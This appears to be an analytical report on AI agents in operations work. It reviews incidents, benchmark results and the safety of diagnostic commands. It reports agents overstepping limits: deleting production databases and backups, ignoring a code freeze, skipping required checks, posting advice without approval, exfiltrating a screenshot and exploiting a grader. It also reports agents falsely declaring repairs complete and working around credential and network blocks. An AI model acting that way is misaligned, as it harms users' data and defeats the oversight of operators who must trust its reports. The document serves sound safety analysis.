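Only the Azure agent was following anything like a runbook. Its error counts as a wrong runbook step in the loss formula, while the Replit and PocketOS incidents count as harmful actions outside the runbook. The DataTalks.Club incident falls between the two, because the owner had asked for a cleanup and accepted the command the agent described. Kiro was apparently making a repair, but no account mentions a written procedure.

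The only direct evidence about agents following runbooks is therefore one incident without a date or a known cost. The improvised cases are still relevant to runbooks because several of them began when the agent met an obstacle and found another way to finish the task. At PocketOS a credential didn't match, at DataTalks.Club the agent could not delete the resources one by one, and in the Azure case the logging service went down.

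Microsoft's article also describes an early test in which the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired while it was preparing a code change. The agent read its own source code, worked out how to start a new login, got a researcher to complete it, and saved the new tokens for later use. Nothing broke, but the agent had replaced a credential that Microsoft's software controlled with one it had obtained itself. The researcher had in effect approved this by logging in.

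Working around obstacles also helps an agent get past a stale runbook step, such as one that uses the old name of the renamed `pg_xlog` directory. The agents in these incidents kept going when it would have been better to stop. Outages are likely to create many such situations, because logs, credentials and monitoring often fail along with the service the agent is trying to repair.

### Instructions that didn't hold

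Lemkin's freeze and Microsoft's five checks were clear instructions, and neither agent followed them. The PocketOS case is less clear. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git records versions of source code, whereas the agent had sent a request to a hosting company, which the rule doesn't literally cover. Any engineer would read the rule more broadly, but written rules tend to have gaps like this because the people who write them list the dangers they know.

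Crane calls the agent's reply a confession and treats it as evidence of what happened, but it deserves the same caution as the Replit agent's talk of panic. His broader conclusion, which doesn't depend on the reply, is that a system prompt is advice to the model and that enforcement has to come from the token system and the API. A commenter on the Hacker News thread that jeremyccrane opened, *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, makes the same point, saying that the model can still produce the text of a destructive command however carefully someone words the prompt.

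Access limits would have helped in most of these cases. Grigorev, in an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, favours limiting what an agent can reach over trying to block every dangerous command. The PocketOS case shows how hard that is in practice. The agent was working in staging and had not been given a production credential, so in principle the company was close to propose-only for production. But a forgotten token on disk let the agent act on production unattended.

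But narrower access would not have prevented the Azure failure, because the agent had only the authority its task required. It used that authority without the evidence it was supposed to collect. Preventing the failure would have required enforcing the agent's instructions in software, so that the shutdown could not run until all five checks had passed.

### Backups within reach of the same command

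A single command at each company, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, deleted the data and the backups that the owners were relying on. Both owners got their data back because their hosting company held another copy that they hadn't known about. Before the recovery, Grigorev was planning for the permanent loss of DataTalks.Club's older courses, and Crane had gone back to PocketOS data from January.

The recorded damage therefore understates the risk. At a host with no spare copy, the same commands would have caused permanent loss. Fixes such as a 48-hour delay or a separate backup reduce L′, the loss from each harmful action, equally whether an agent or a person makes the mistake, but they don't make the agent's mistake less likely.

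### What case reports cannot show

Nobody publishes a list of the times an agent had production access and nothing happened, so the incidents cannot give a failure rate. The case for withholding the credential depends partly on that rate. In the earlier example, withholding the credential was worth as much as good checking if one session in a thousand led to a harmful action and each such action did as much harm as a four-hour outage. If each action means a day lost, as at DataTalks.Club, the break-even rate falls to about one session in 6,000. The five incidents are compatible with a true rate far above or far below either figure. They also overstate the typical harm, because a harmful action that took two minutes to undo would rarely be reported.

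The largest attempt to count these incidents comes from the security company Cyera. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records and pick out relevant cases, then reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses, including 188 in which no outside attacker was involved. Their largest subgroup is 65 cases of deleted data or code.

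These figures are a vendor's count, and Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) promotes a product that the company launched to address this risk. The three categories add up to 218 incidents (59, 22 and 137), and the article does not explain how that total relates to 188 or 344. It describes the 188 as involving corporate production environments, but its examples of damage include a private user's Windows drive and transfers between one person's cryptocurrency wallets.

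Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible, but if use grew as fast as incidents, the risk per session did not change. They also believe that companies keep many incidents quiet, especially those that caused little visible damage, so the number of incidents is uncertain too.

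Other people's summaries of a case also introduce mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But 30 hours is roughly the time between the deletion and Crane's post, and his customers were already working from the old backup by then. Halamish and Tokarev, writing a month after the recovery, still describe some of the data as permanently lost. They also present the two Amazon outages as established, without mentioning Amazon's denial. Fortune (2026) attributes the DataTalks.Club deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake created the duplicates, but the production system disappeared only after the missing state file was restored, so readers relying on Fortune's account would guard against the wrong step.

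Most of the first-hand accounts come from people or companies with something at stake. Crane was in dispute with his suppliers and had contacted lawyers. Railway was defending its product, and it recommends its own agent in the same article. Amazon sells Kiro, and Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent. Microsoft uses its four examples of failure to introduce an architecture that it wants customers to trust. Admissions that count against the writer are easier to believe, such as Grigorev's account of letting the destroy command run or Railway's concession about its tokens. Tom's Hardware had heard nothing from Cursor or Anthropic about PocketOS when it reported the recovery.

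We also lack a comparison with people. The customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume on 13 April did by hand nearly what the PocketOS agent did. His loss led to a forum thread with one reply, while Good Morning America covered PocketOS. If reporters and researchers collect deletions by agents but not those by engineers, agents will look more dangerous than people whether or not they are. A fair test would give both the same faults to repair and compare the results.

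## How well do agents diagnose and repair faults in tests?

Researchers can break a copy of a system on purpose, have an agent try to repair it, and then reset the copy. Because they know how many attempts were made, they can calculate a success rate, which they can't do from a collection of incidents.

### How a test works

The copy is usually a demonstration application made of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. It runs on Kubernetes, software for managing such programs across many machines, while a load generator imitates customers. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems built this way. In one, a script gives a social network's user service the wrong network port. The agent has to work this out from metrics, logs and records of individual requests. It can also run any command in `kubectl`, the Kubernetes command-line tool, to inspect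 or change the system.

The agent first submits a written diagnosis. Another language model compares it with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions about which component failed, what was wrong with it and how far the damage spread. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, that model agreed with a human expert 95% of the time. The agent then repairs the system and reports that it has finished, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy.

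Clark and colleagues ran every problem with and without "noise", meaning brief disturbances that are unrelated to the fault and clear up by themselves. Each cell below gives the result without noise, then with it.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
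| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Stratus is a research agent built for operations work, and some of its developers also built SREGym. Clark and colleagues attribute Stratus's high repair rate to its ability to undo a failed repair and try again.

After a correct diagnosis, agents repaired the fault in 68% to 89% of cases, depending on the agent and the noise. After a wrong one, they still repaired it in 22% to 62%. Some recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy without knowing the cause, while others kept changing things until the failure went away. In runs without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made 3.8 repair attempts on average after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. Extra attempts do little harm on a test system, but in production each one is another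 state-changing command based on a mistaken theory. Under propose-only, an engineer would have to run each of them herself, and she would probably doubt the diagnosis by the third.

Agents did worse on unfamiliar kinds of fault. When the test made a disk return intermittent read errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never suggested examining the disk. On 13 problems of types not found in earlier suites, Claude Code correctly diagnosed and repaired the fault in 28.2% of runs without noise, compared with 60.8% on problems taken from those suites. With noise, its score on the 13 problems rose to 48.7%, which suggests that scores based on only 39 runs are unstable.

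### Easier grading in the older suites

Of the two earlier suites, AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench passes one if the alert has cleared (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026, *Incident-Arena*). Clark and colleagues point out that a loop that only restarts programs can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the fault. Grading by the alert would also pass the wrong repair in the full-disk example.

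In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the highest recent AIOpsLab result. Their system solved 66.3% of 86 tasks, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system, but they counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On 63 of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.3%, and a small model they had trained scored 42.9% with one attempt per task. AIOpsLab's tasks include detecting and locating faults as well as repairing them, so none of these figures is a repair rate. A best-of-five score is also a poor guide to production, where failed attempts would affect real users.

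ITBench-AA, a successor to ITBench, has 59 tasks in which the agent names the cause of a fault from recorded data but repairs nothing. Fu and colleagues cite its 2026 announcement, which reported that frontier models scored below 50%. In the earlier, original OpenRCA tests, which also used recorded data, the best agent solved 11.34% of 335 cases. Diagnosis scores depend heavily on the grading. On the newer version of OpenRCA, Zhao and colleagues report that agents named a correct service in 76.0% of cases but identified the complete set of causes in only 20.7%.

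### The newest models and stricter checks

Fu and colleagues tested current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 repair tasks. The tasks use an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat service modelled on Slack. An agent has up to an hour. After it stops, a program measures errors and response times for three minutes while simulated customers keep using the application. The program also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It checks that protected data is intact and fails any agent that changed a setting outside the task's permitted list. Fu and colleagues don't grade diagnosis, because their automatic checks of it proved unreliable.

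Across 3,000 trials, the best combination of model and reasoning setting passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over all reasoning settings, the results were:

| Model | Repairs that passed every check |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% |
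| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% |

These averages imply an overall pass rate of about 38%, whereas the 1,948 failures that Fu and colleagues analyse imply 35%, so the exact counts may be slightly off. Longer reasoning raised the pass rate only slightly. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, it rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost of a trial more than doubled.

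In 1,638 trials, the agent took every action in the reference solution, but 41% of these trials still failed. In about half of those failures, the agent stopped too early, before a backlog had cleared or while damaged records remained. In nearly all the others, it broke a safety rule, often because it kept making changes. In 145 trials it moved a maintenance window to another unsafe time, and in 38 it corrected the limit on database connections and then raised it past the permitted maximum.

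Agents also reported success when they had done only part of the job. On tasks with several faults, 595 trials ended with only some of the necessary actions taken, and in 549 of them the agent declared the repair complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports the same problem outside operations. In AppWorld, which tests coding agents on tasks in personal apps, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly declare completion. Requiring a person to approve each command doesn't prevent this, because an agent that stops too early proposes no further commands, so someone has to check the service itself.

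### Many faults at once

Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, tested agents on a continuous stream of faults. They injected about 60 faults in an hour, so that around six were active at any time, and woke the agent every two minutes. They did not tell the agent when a fault began, and each fault disappeared after four to twelve minutes whether or not the agent had repaired it. They scored ten methods on grouping the alerts, locating the cause and repairing the fault in time.

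The best score was 41.3 out of 100. The best method located 49% of the faults, but no method repaired more than 2.4% while they were active. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service, then made two configuration changes that didn't help and submitted a patch that the test's safety layer rejected. It reached the correct rollback two minutes before the fault expired.

A fixed runbook script with no language model came second, with 33.5, and had the highest repair rate. But it left users 11% worse off than if nobody had done anything. Of the 19 combinations of method and model, seven left users worse off than no action, one of them by less than 1%. The worst increased the harm to users by half.

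This test probably understates what agents could do under ordinary conditions. Tian and colleagues deliberately made the schedule much busier than a typical hour in production, and they used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. One agent handled no faults from start to finish under the full schedule but handled 16.7% when there were only five, although the two setups also differed in other ways. The test's comparison with taking no action, which most suites lack, is still useful because a repair rate can't show whether an agent's failed attempts made the outage worse.

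### Agents that follow written guides

None of these suites includes a runbook for the agent to follow. Mao and colleagues tested StepFly, their guide-following system, on real Microsoft guides and incidents. It succeeded in about 94% of cases with GPT-4.1 and about 84% with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. If a typical guide has ten steps and errors are independent, a 94% success rate means each step succeeds more than 99% of the time.

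Agents without StepFly's graph of permitted steps often failed to follow a guide's branches correctly, and the query errors described earlier were another main cause of failure. The graph also shows which steps are independent, and running those in parallel cut execution time by 33% to 70% on the guides that allowed it.

The 94% mostly measures diagnosis rather than repair, because Mao and colleagues picked guides that rely on common sources such as logs, metrics and deployment records. In the guide for drops in availability, the agent would succeed by correctly recommending a rollback, and someone would still have to perform it. The models are from early 2025, and newer ones might need less help to follow the guides.

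Written procedures also seem to help agents locate faults. Zhao and colleagues cite Flow-of-Action, a system that gives a group of agents standard operating procedures to follow. It located the fault in 64.01% of cases, compared with 35.50% for an agent without procedures.

There is less evidence from actual on-call work. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, followed a team of eight engineers at Amazon Web Services for 17 weeks and 232 incident tickets. For each ticket, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet searched the team's runbook, looked through logs and posted advice, typically within 36 seconds. The engineers decided what to do. When they closed a ticket, another agent compared the advice with the actual solution and suggested edits to the runbook.

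The engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it. But the study had no comparison group, and the resolution times varied too much to show an effect. Tickets from automatic alarms took less than a day on average to resolve in the last week of the first phase and almost nine days in one week of the second. D'Antonio and Xie measured resolution times and how often engineers edited the runbook, but not how often the agent's advice was right.

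### Staying within the permitted limits

The incidents at Replit and PocketOS involved actions nobody had asked for, so a useful test has to record more than whether the service recovered. In 448 of the failed trials in Incident-Arena, the agent changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change. Most of these changes were in a different part of the system from the fault, and 51 altered protected settings on a PostgreSQL server. Unpermitted changes appeared in a quarter to a third of failed trials for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.7 and two other models, but in only about a tenth for GPT-6 Astra.

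Incomplete instructions may make this worse. Fu and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Ji and colleagues, who gave coding agents incomplete instructions for operations work. The agents overstepped a limit in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Runbooks are often incomplete too, judging by Microsoft engineers' complaints about missing information.

In SRE-Marathon, no agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole application or reading protected secrets. But with one method, 22% to 35% of the changes affected services unrelated to the incident the agent was handling.

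In an early version of Incident-Arena, an agent used a flaw in the setup to run its own commands on the machine that graded it. Fu and colleagues then blocked this access. As at PocketOS, nobody had meant to give the agent the access it used. People who build a test can't score the misuse of such access if they don't know it exists.

At least one benchmark has tested people and agents on the same faults. In DBA-Bench (Chen and colleagues, 2026), cited by Fu and colleagues, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems on live PostgreSQL servers, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%. This is probably the most relevant comparison for the full-disk fault, which involves the same kind of work, though newer models might well narrow the gap.

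### How strong the evidence is

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence by the setting in which researchers collected it.

| Grade | Setting | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design that nobody has validated | That the design is feasible |
| E1 | Benchmarks, including injected faults | How accurate systems are compared with one another |
| E2 | Past production incidents, replayed offline | Accuracy on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
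| E3 | A deployment or a user study | That people use the system, not that outcomes improved |
| E4 | A controlled trial in production that measures recovery and harm | Whether outcomes improved |

The grade applies only to the part of a system that the researchers evaluated. If a company collects logs in production but tests its agent's diagnoses offline, the evidence for those diagnoses counts as offline. On this scale, every score from a fault-injection suite is graded E1.

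Twelve of the 22 systems in the audit have E3 evidence, but most of it concerns advice or investigation. The two that can make changes, Nissist and Stratus, both lack E4 evidence. Nissist carries out the repair steps that its software supports and leaves the rest to the on-call engineer. Its developers tested it in a user study with 20 engineers and five incidents. The evidence for Stratus comes from benchmarks.

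Both of those systems act without a person approving each action, so the audit contains no test of approve-then-execute. Microsoft and Amazon sell approve-then-execute products and may have private results.

Zhao and colleagues found E4 evidence only for Narya, a system outside the audit that isn't built on a language model. Narya predicts virtual machine failures and takes preventive measures from a small fixed set, and its developers measured the results in production over fifteen months. Such trials are therefore possible, at least when the list of actions is short. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, which reviews a broader literature that includes network operations. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less for agents that change configurations or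 execute repairs.

### What a high repair score leaves open

Even if a future agent repaired 95% of the faults in a suite, a company couldn't conclude that the agent should have write access to production.

Researchers start each trial with a fresh copy of the system, and an agent that deletes the database gets the same failing score as one that runs out of time. For the owner of an online shop, the deletion would be worse. Many test suites also don't check for side effects. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, AIOpsLab, ITBench's repair tasks and SREGym have no stated check for damage outside the repair.

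The average also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. An agent with a 95% success rate fails at ten of 200 repairs. If each failure adds ten minutes to an outage, the total is 100 minutes. If nine add ten minutes each and the tenth deletes a database that takes a day to restore, the total is 1,530 minutes, about fifteen times as much, even though the success rate is the same.

Ruling out rare disasters also takes a very large number of trials. If the true disaster rate is r, the chance of seeing no disaster in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 trials without a disaster would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000, the break-even rate in the earlier loss example. Showing that it is below one in 6,000, the break-even rate for day-long losses, would take about 18,000 such trials. GPT-6 Astra had 300 trials in Incident-Arena,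 so even a record with no disasters would have ruled out only rates above one in 100. Those trials also repeated the same 20 tasks, so they were not really independent.

A test result also depends on the permissions the agent had. The agents in Incident-Arena had no general credentials for the cluster and could use only the narrow controls each task provided. A 64% success rate under those limits is weak evidence of what the same model would do with an engineer's full access, where a wrong repair could affect much more of the system.

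## Are diagnostic commands safe to hand over?

The evidence for agents is strongest where they only read and diagnose. A common rule lets an agent read freely but requires it to ask before it writes, and Microsoft applies this rule to its own agent in production. The rule depends on software being able to tell a read from a write and on reads being harmless, but some commands that engineers routinely use violate one of these assumptions.

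### Reads that change data

Suppose the online shop has a nightly job that deletes old orders, and the job has become slow. An engineer would usually start with `EXPLAIN`, which prints PostgreSQL's plan for a statement and an estimate of its cost. If she adds the word `ANALYZE`, she also gets measured times. To measure them, PostgreSQL has to execute the statement, so this command deletes the orders and then prints a report on how long that took:

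`EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2024-01-01';`

According to PostgreSQL's *EXPLAIN*, the database discards any rows a query would have returned, but all other side effects happen as usual. Even people who follow the database closely can miss this. In *Explain Analyze (Rollback off) Suggestion*, Johnston (2020) told the PostgreSQL developers' mailing list that he had not fully appreciated the behaviour and did not find it obvious.

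The manual's precaution is to open a transaction with `BEGIN`, run the command and then undo it with `ROLLBACK`. The rollback restores the orders, but the deletion still runs first. Other sessions that need to change those rows have to wait until the rollback, and PostgreSQL writes the deletion to its write-ahead log, where the record stays afterwards. On a server whose log has filled 95% of the disk, timing a large deletion could use up the rest.

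The full-disk runbook contains a simpler example. The command that lists the replication slots and the command that drops `orders_replica_2` both begin with `select`.

### Reads that slow down a live service

Redis is an in-memory database that websites use for caches, login sessions and job queues. The command `KEYS *` lists every key in it. Redis' documentation page *KEYS* lists four access categories for the command, including "read" and "dangerous", and advises extreme care in production. If an administrator gives an agent access to every command in the "read" category, the agent can run `KEYS`.

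The danger is that Redis handles requests one at a time, so all other requests wait while it lists the keys. According to Redis, an entry-level laptop can scan a million keys in 40 milliseconds, a delay no customer would notice. But the time grows with the number of keys, so at that speed 50 million would take two seconds and 250 million would take ten.

At GitLab, three monitoring programs regularly ping the primary Redis server, and a replica takes over if two of them get no answer for ten seconds. The replicas run slightly behind, so an unplanned failover can lose data that the old primary had already accepted. A read that kept the primary from answering for ten seconds could therefore cause data loss, though probably only on a very large server or one that was already overloaded. The slowdowns GitLab has seen came from bursts of client traffic and unusually large requests.

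`SCAN` is the safer way to list keys, because it returns them in small batches and other requests can run in between. Upstash, which hosts Redis databases, makes `KEYS` return an error on any database with more than 100,000 entries.

Sometimes the same read is safe on one server and risky on another. GitLab's engineers find their largest Redis keys by scanning the whole database. They warn against running the scan on a primary, and a daily job runs it on a replica. The runbook also gives a command for running it by hand, `sudo gitlab-redis-cli --bigkeys`, which scans whichever server the engineer or agent is logged in to.

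A heap dump can stall a program in a different way. Java programs keep their objects in an area of memory called the heap, and an engineer who suspects a memory leak can save a copy of it with `jcmd`'s `GC.heap_dump` subcommand. Oracle rates the command's impact as high, depending on the heap's size and content. Unless the engineer adds `-all`, the command also requests a full garbage collection, which clears out objects the program no longer uses. The OpenJDK 26 manual has the same warning.

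A program may not respond while it writes a heap dump. Atlassian's *How to capture Java Heap dumps before Full GC in Confluence* discusses an application that paused for 15 seconds to collect garbage. The dump also takes up disk space. Atlassian's *How to capture Java Heap dumps before Full GC in Jira* gives the example of a 28-gigabyte heap that produces a 28-gigabyte file. An agent diagnosing a problem on a nearly full server could fill the disk by taking a heap dump.

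### Secrets, customer data and outsiders' text

GitLab's Redis runbook tells engineers who want to see live traffic to log in to the primary and run `sudo gitlab-redis-cli monitor`, which prints every command that Redis processes, including the values. In a benchmark that Redis' *MONITOR* page calls unscientific, one session cut the rate of write commands from about 95,000 a second to 42,000. The values can also be sensitive, because some of GitLab's Redis servers hold users' web sessions and others hold the output of customers' automated builds. Upstash warns that the command can expose sensitive data and advises running it briefly, and on non-production data where possible.

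The values scroll past on the screen when an engineer runs this command, but they become part of the model's input when an agent runs it. The agent may then repeat them in a summary or save them for later.

During an investigation, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent found a credential that a customer had left in a code repository. The agent included the credential in its findings and also stored it in memory, with a note that warned against using it. The note didn't address the two extra copies, which were in places nobody would think to check when replacing the credential.

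In another case, Microsoft's agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert, but it had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the screenshot and read the text that came back. The screenshot was a test image, so the upload exposed no customer data. A real one might have contained some, and nobody at Microsoft had vetted the service. The agent's prompt prohibited sending such data out, but the network did not block the request.

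The agent changed nothing in production in either case, so a rule that blocks only writes would have allowed both. Neither case involved an attacker, but logs and tickets can contain text from outsiders that misleads an agent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also list this risk.

Reading a secret can also give an agent write access. Kubernetes stores passwords and tokens in objects called secrets, and `kubectl get secrets --all-namespaces -o yaml` prints all of them. Aqua Security's *Manage secrets* rates permission to do this as critical and close to full administrator rights, because at least one of those tokens usually belongs to an account that can do anything in the cluster. Newer versions of Kubernetes no longer create such tokens automatically, so this may be less true of recent clusters. But the PocketOS deletion also started with an agent reading a token, which was stored in a file.

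### Why agents should read anyway

Most runbook steps only gather information. In the full-disk example, four of the five steps do, and an agent that couldn't run them would need an engineer to paste in each result. Google's alert assistant, which can only read, gathers its information before an engineer has seen the alert. Microsoft's agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident. If 200 of them were reads and an engineer took ten seconds to approve each, the approvals would take her more than half an hour.

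Companies can make diagnostic reads safer by sending heavy queries to a replica, so that they don't slow down the primary. In PostgreSQL, a replica also refuses writes, and no session can override this. But if the primary fails and the replica takes over, existing sessions stay connected and can start writing, so an agent that connected to a read-only replica could then change the live database.

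A replica doesn't protect customer data either, since it holds the same rows. It also can't help with a fault in the primary itself, because the replica has its own disk and replication slots. Commands that check the primary's disk or slots have to run on the primary.

PostgreSQL's `statement_timeout` setting aborts any statement that runs longer than a chosen time. It is off by default. According to postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for PostgreSQL's settings, ordinary users can change it for themselves. The limit will stop an accidentally slow query, but an agent that tends to work around obstacles could raise it and try again.

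Microsoft is trying out software that redacts secrets from the output before the text reaches the model. The timing matters because, in the credential case, the agent's note came after the credential had spread. The software can remove only what it recognises, and a customer's address in the middle of an error message is much harder to find than an access key in a standard format.

Microsoft has also closed the route that the screenshot took. The agent's environment can now connect only to destinations that Microsoft permits, and the agent can't change the list. If the agent tries to contact a text-recognition service, the request is blocked. But a secret could still leak through some of the permitted destinations. For example, an agent that needs GitHub for its work could post a secret there.

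### Database roles and lists of permitted commands

The simplest way to restrict an agent to reading data is to check each command against a list of permitted names, such as `SELECT` and `EXPLAIN`. That list would let through `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE`, which runs the delete, and a `SELECT` that drops a replication slot. Somebody could add exceptions for those two, but PostgreSQL also lets developers write their own functions, and a `SELECT` that calls one can change any number of tables. Whoever maintains the list would have to know what every function does.

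A list also works only where the software enforces it. Microsoft recently fixed a gap that let its agent carry out an action blocked in one tool by using another.

Restricting the database role, the account a session runs under, avoids both problems. PostgreSQL checks the role's privileges when a statement tries to use a table, regardless of the statement's wording or the tool that sent it. If the agent's role has no right to delete from `orders`, `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE` fails. A function that tries the same deletion also fails, unless an administrator has set it to run with its owner's rights. Dropping a replication slot fails too, unless the role has superuser or replication rights.

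Read-only transactions give weaker protection. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists the commands that the database refuses in this mode, including `DELETE` and `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` of a `DELETE`. The list doesn't include calls to functions such as the one that drops a replication slot. On a primary, an agent whose role can write could also start another transaction without read-only mode, because the mode is set within the session.

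PostgreSQL comes with a monitoring role, `pg_monitor`, which can read the server's settings and statistics. Ending other people's sessions requires a separate role. For the full-disk fault, `pg_monitor` is safer than the commands in the runbook. Running `du` on `pg_wal` usually requires logging in as the operating-system user that owns the database's files, and that user can also delete them. With `pg_monitor`, the agent can get the sizes of the log files from the function `pg_ls_waldir()` but can't delete anything.

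Even this role carries risks. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, some of its monitoring functions may lock tables for a long time. These locks don't block ordinary reads and writes, but they can delay changes to a table's structure. The role can also see the text of other sessions' queries, which may contain customers' names or email addresses. An agent without write access therefore still needs the other protections.

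### Which steps can run unasked

With these protections, an agent can reasonably run most diagnostic commands without asking. The exceptions are mainly commands that can stall a live service or print its data.

| Diagnostic step | Can it run unasked? | Conditions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Reading metrics, disk use and the list of replication slots | Yes | Through a monitoring role, not a login that can delete files |
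| Plain `EXPLAIN` | Yes | It plans the statement without executing it |
| Querying tables | Yes, on a replica | With a time limit and a role that can't write, and only on tables the agent needs |
| Reading application logs | Yes | With redaction and restricted network access |
| Listing Redis keys with `SCAN` | Yes | In small batches |
| `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` | Only for queries on a replica | It executes the statement, sometimes much more slowly than usual |
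| `KEYS`, or a key-size scan on a primary | No | Other requests may have to wait |
| Heap dump | No | It can pause the program and fill the disk |
| `MONITOR` in Redis | No | It slows the server and prints customers' data |
| Reading stored passwords and tokens | Never | They may let the agent act as somebody else |

A person can help decide whether to take a heap dump, which pauses the program. If the program has already stopped serving customers, the pause does almost no further harm, and restarting without a dump would destroy the evidence of the leak. If the program is slow but customers can still pay, a 15-second pause could interrupt their purchases. The engineer on call may know which of these is happening before the agent does, and she can also decide whether the evidence is worth the interruption.

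## Which errors get through when a person runs the agent's command?

If an engineer runs every command herself, an agent's mistake reaches production only when she fails to notice it. In March 2026, employees at Meta and Amazon caused incidents by following wrong advice from an agent. Neither company has published the advice, so it isn't clear whether it included an exact command or only described what to do.

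### Meta: a wrong answer on an internal forum

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer had one of the company's agents analyse it. According to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which draws on internal messages and an incident report, the agent then posted an answer without the engineer's approval. The employee who had asked followed the advice. This gave engineers access to company and user data they were not authorised to see.

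The exposure lasted about two hours, slightly less according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* and slightly more according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level, but said that "no user data was mishandled". Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* cites a source who knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, and adds that this may have been luck.

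The agent skipped an approval by posting its answer before the engineer who started it could read it, but a person made the change that exposed the data. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* quotes Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, as saying the incident would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks". That engineer also knew from a disclaimer in the footer that the answer came from a bot, but the disclaimer was evidently not enough to prevent the error.

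It is a lot to expect someone to have "known better" when they asked because they didn't know the answer. Engineers probably rely on agents most when a system is unfamiliar, which is when they are least able to judge a proposal. Other checks seem more promising. Someone who owned the system could have reviewed the change, or the software could have shown how many people would gain access. According to Engadget, Meta's internal report named further causes, but the press accounts don't specify them.

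ITPro quotes Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, as saying that the agent needed only a person who trusted it, not privileged access. The employee's own permissions provided the access. If the agent had only been able to propose commands, the employee would still have trusted it and had the same permissions.

### Amazon: advice from an outdated wiki

Amazon's shopping site and app had several outages within about a week in March 2026. Amazon said that in one of them, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

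An old wiki page often contains hints of its age, such as the date of the last edit or the name of a team that no longer exists. If an agent rewrites the page as fresh advice, those hints can disappear. The agent may also update an old command so that it runs when the original would have failed. The stale page is then harder to notice than the stale steps in GitLab's runbook, which fail with an error saying that `pg_xlog` doesn't exist.

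Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and blames its systems for letting a user error have a broader impact than it should have. It also says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools false. It has since updated its internal guidance.

Press accounts differ on several of these points. In a briefing note quoted in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. He wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according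 to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon says the Financial Times later corrected some of its initial claims.

NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages* cites a Business Insider report, based on internal documents, about another set of rules. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical systems would need two people to review each change. Amazon's denial concerns requirements for engineers working with AI tools, so these rules are consistent with it if they apply whether or not an engineer used AI. The sign-off rule reported by the Financial Times is harder to reconcile with the denial.

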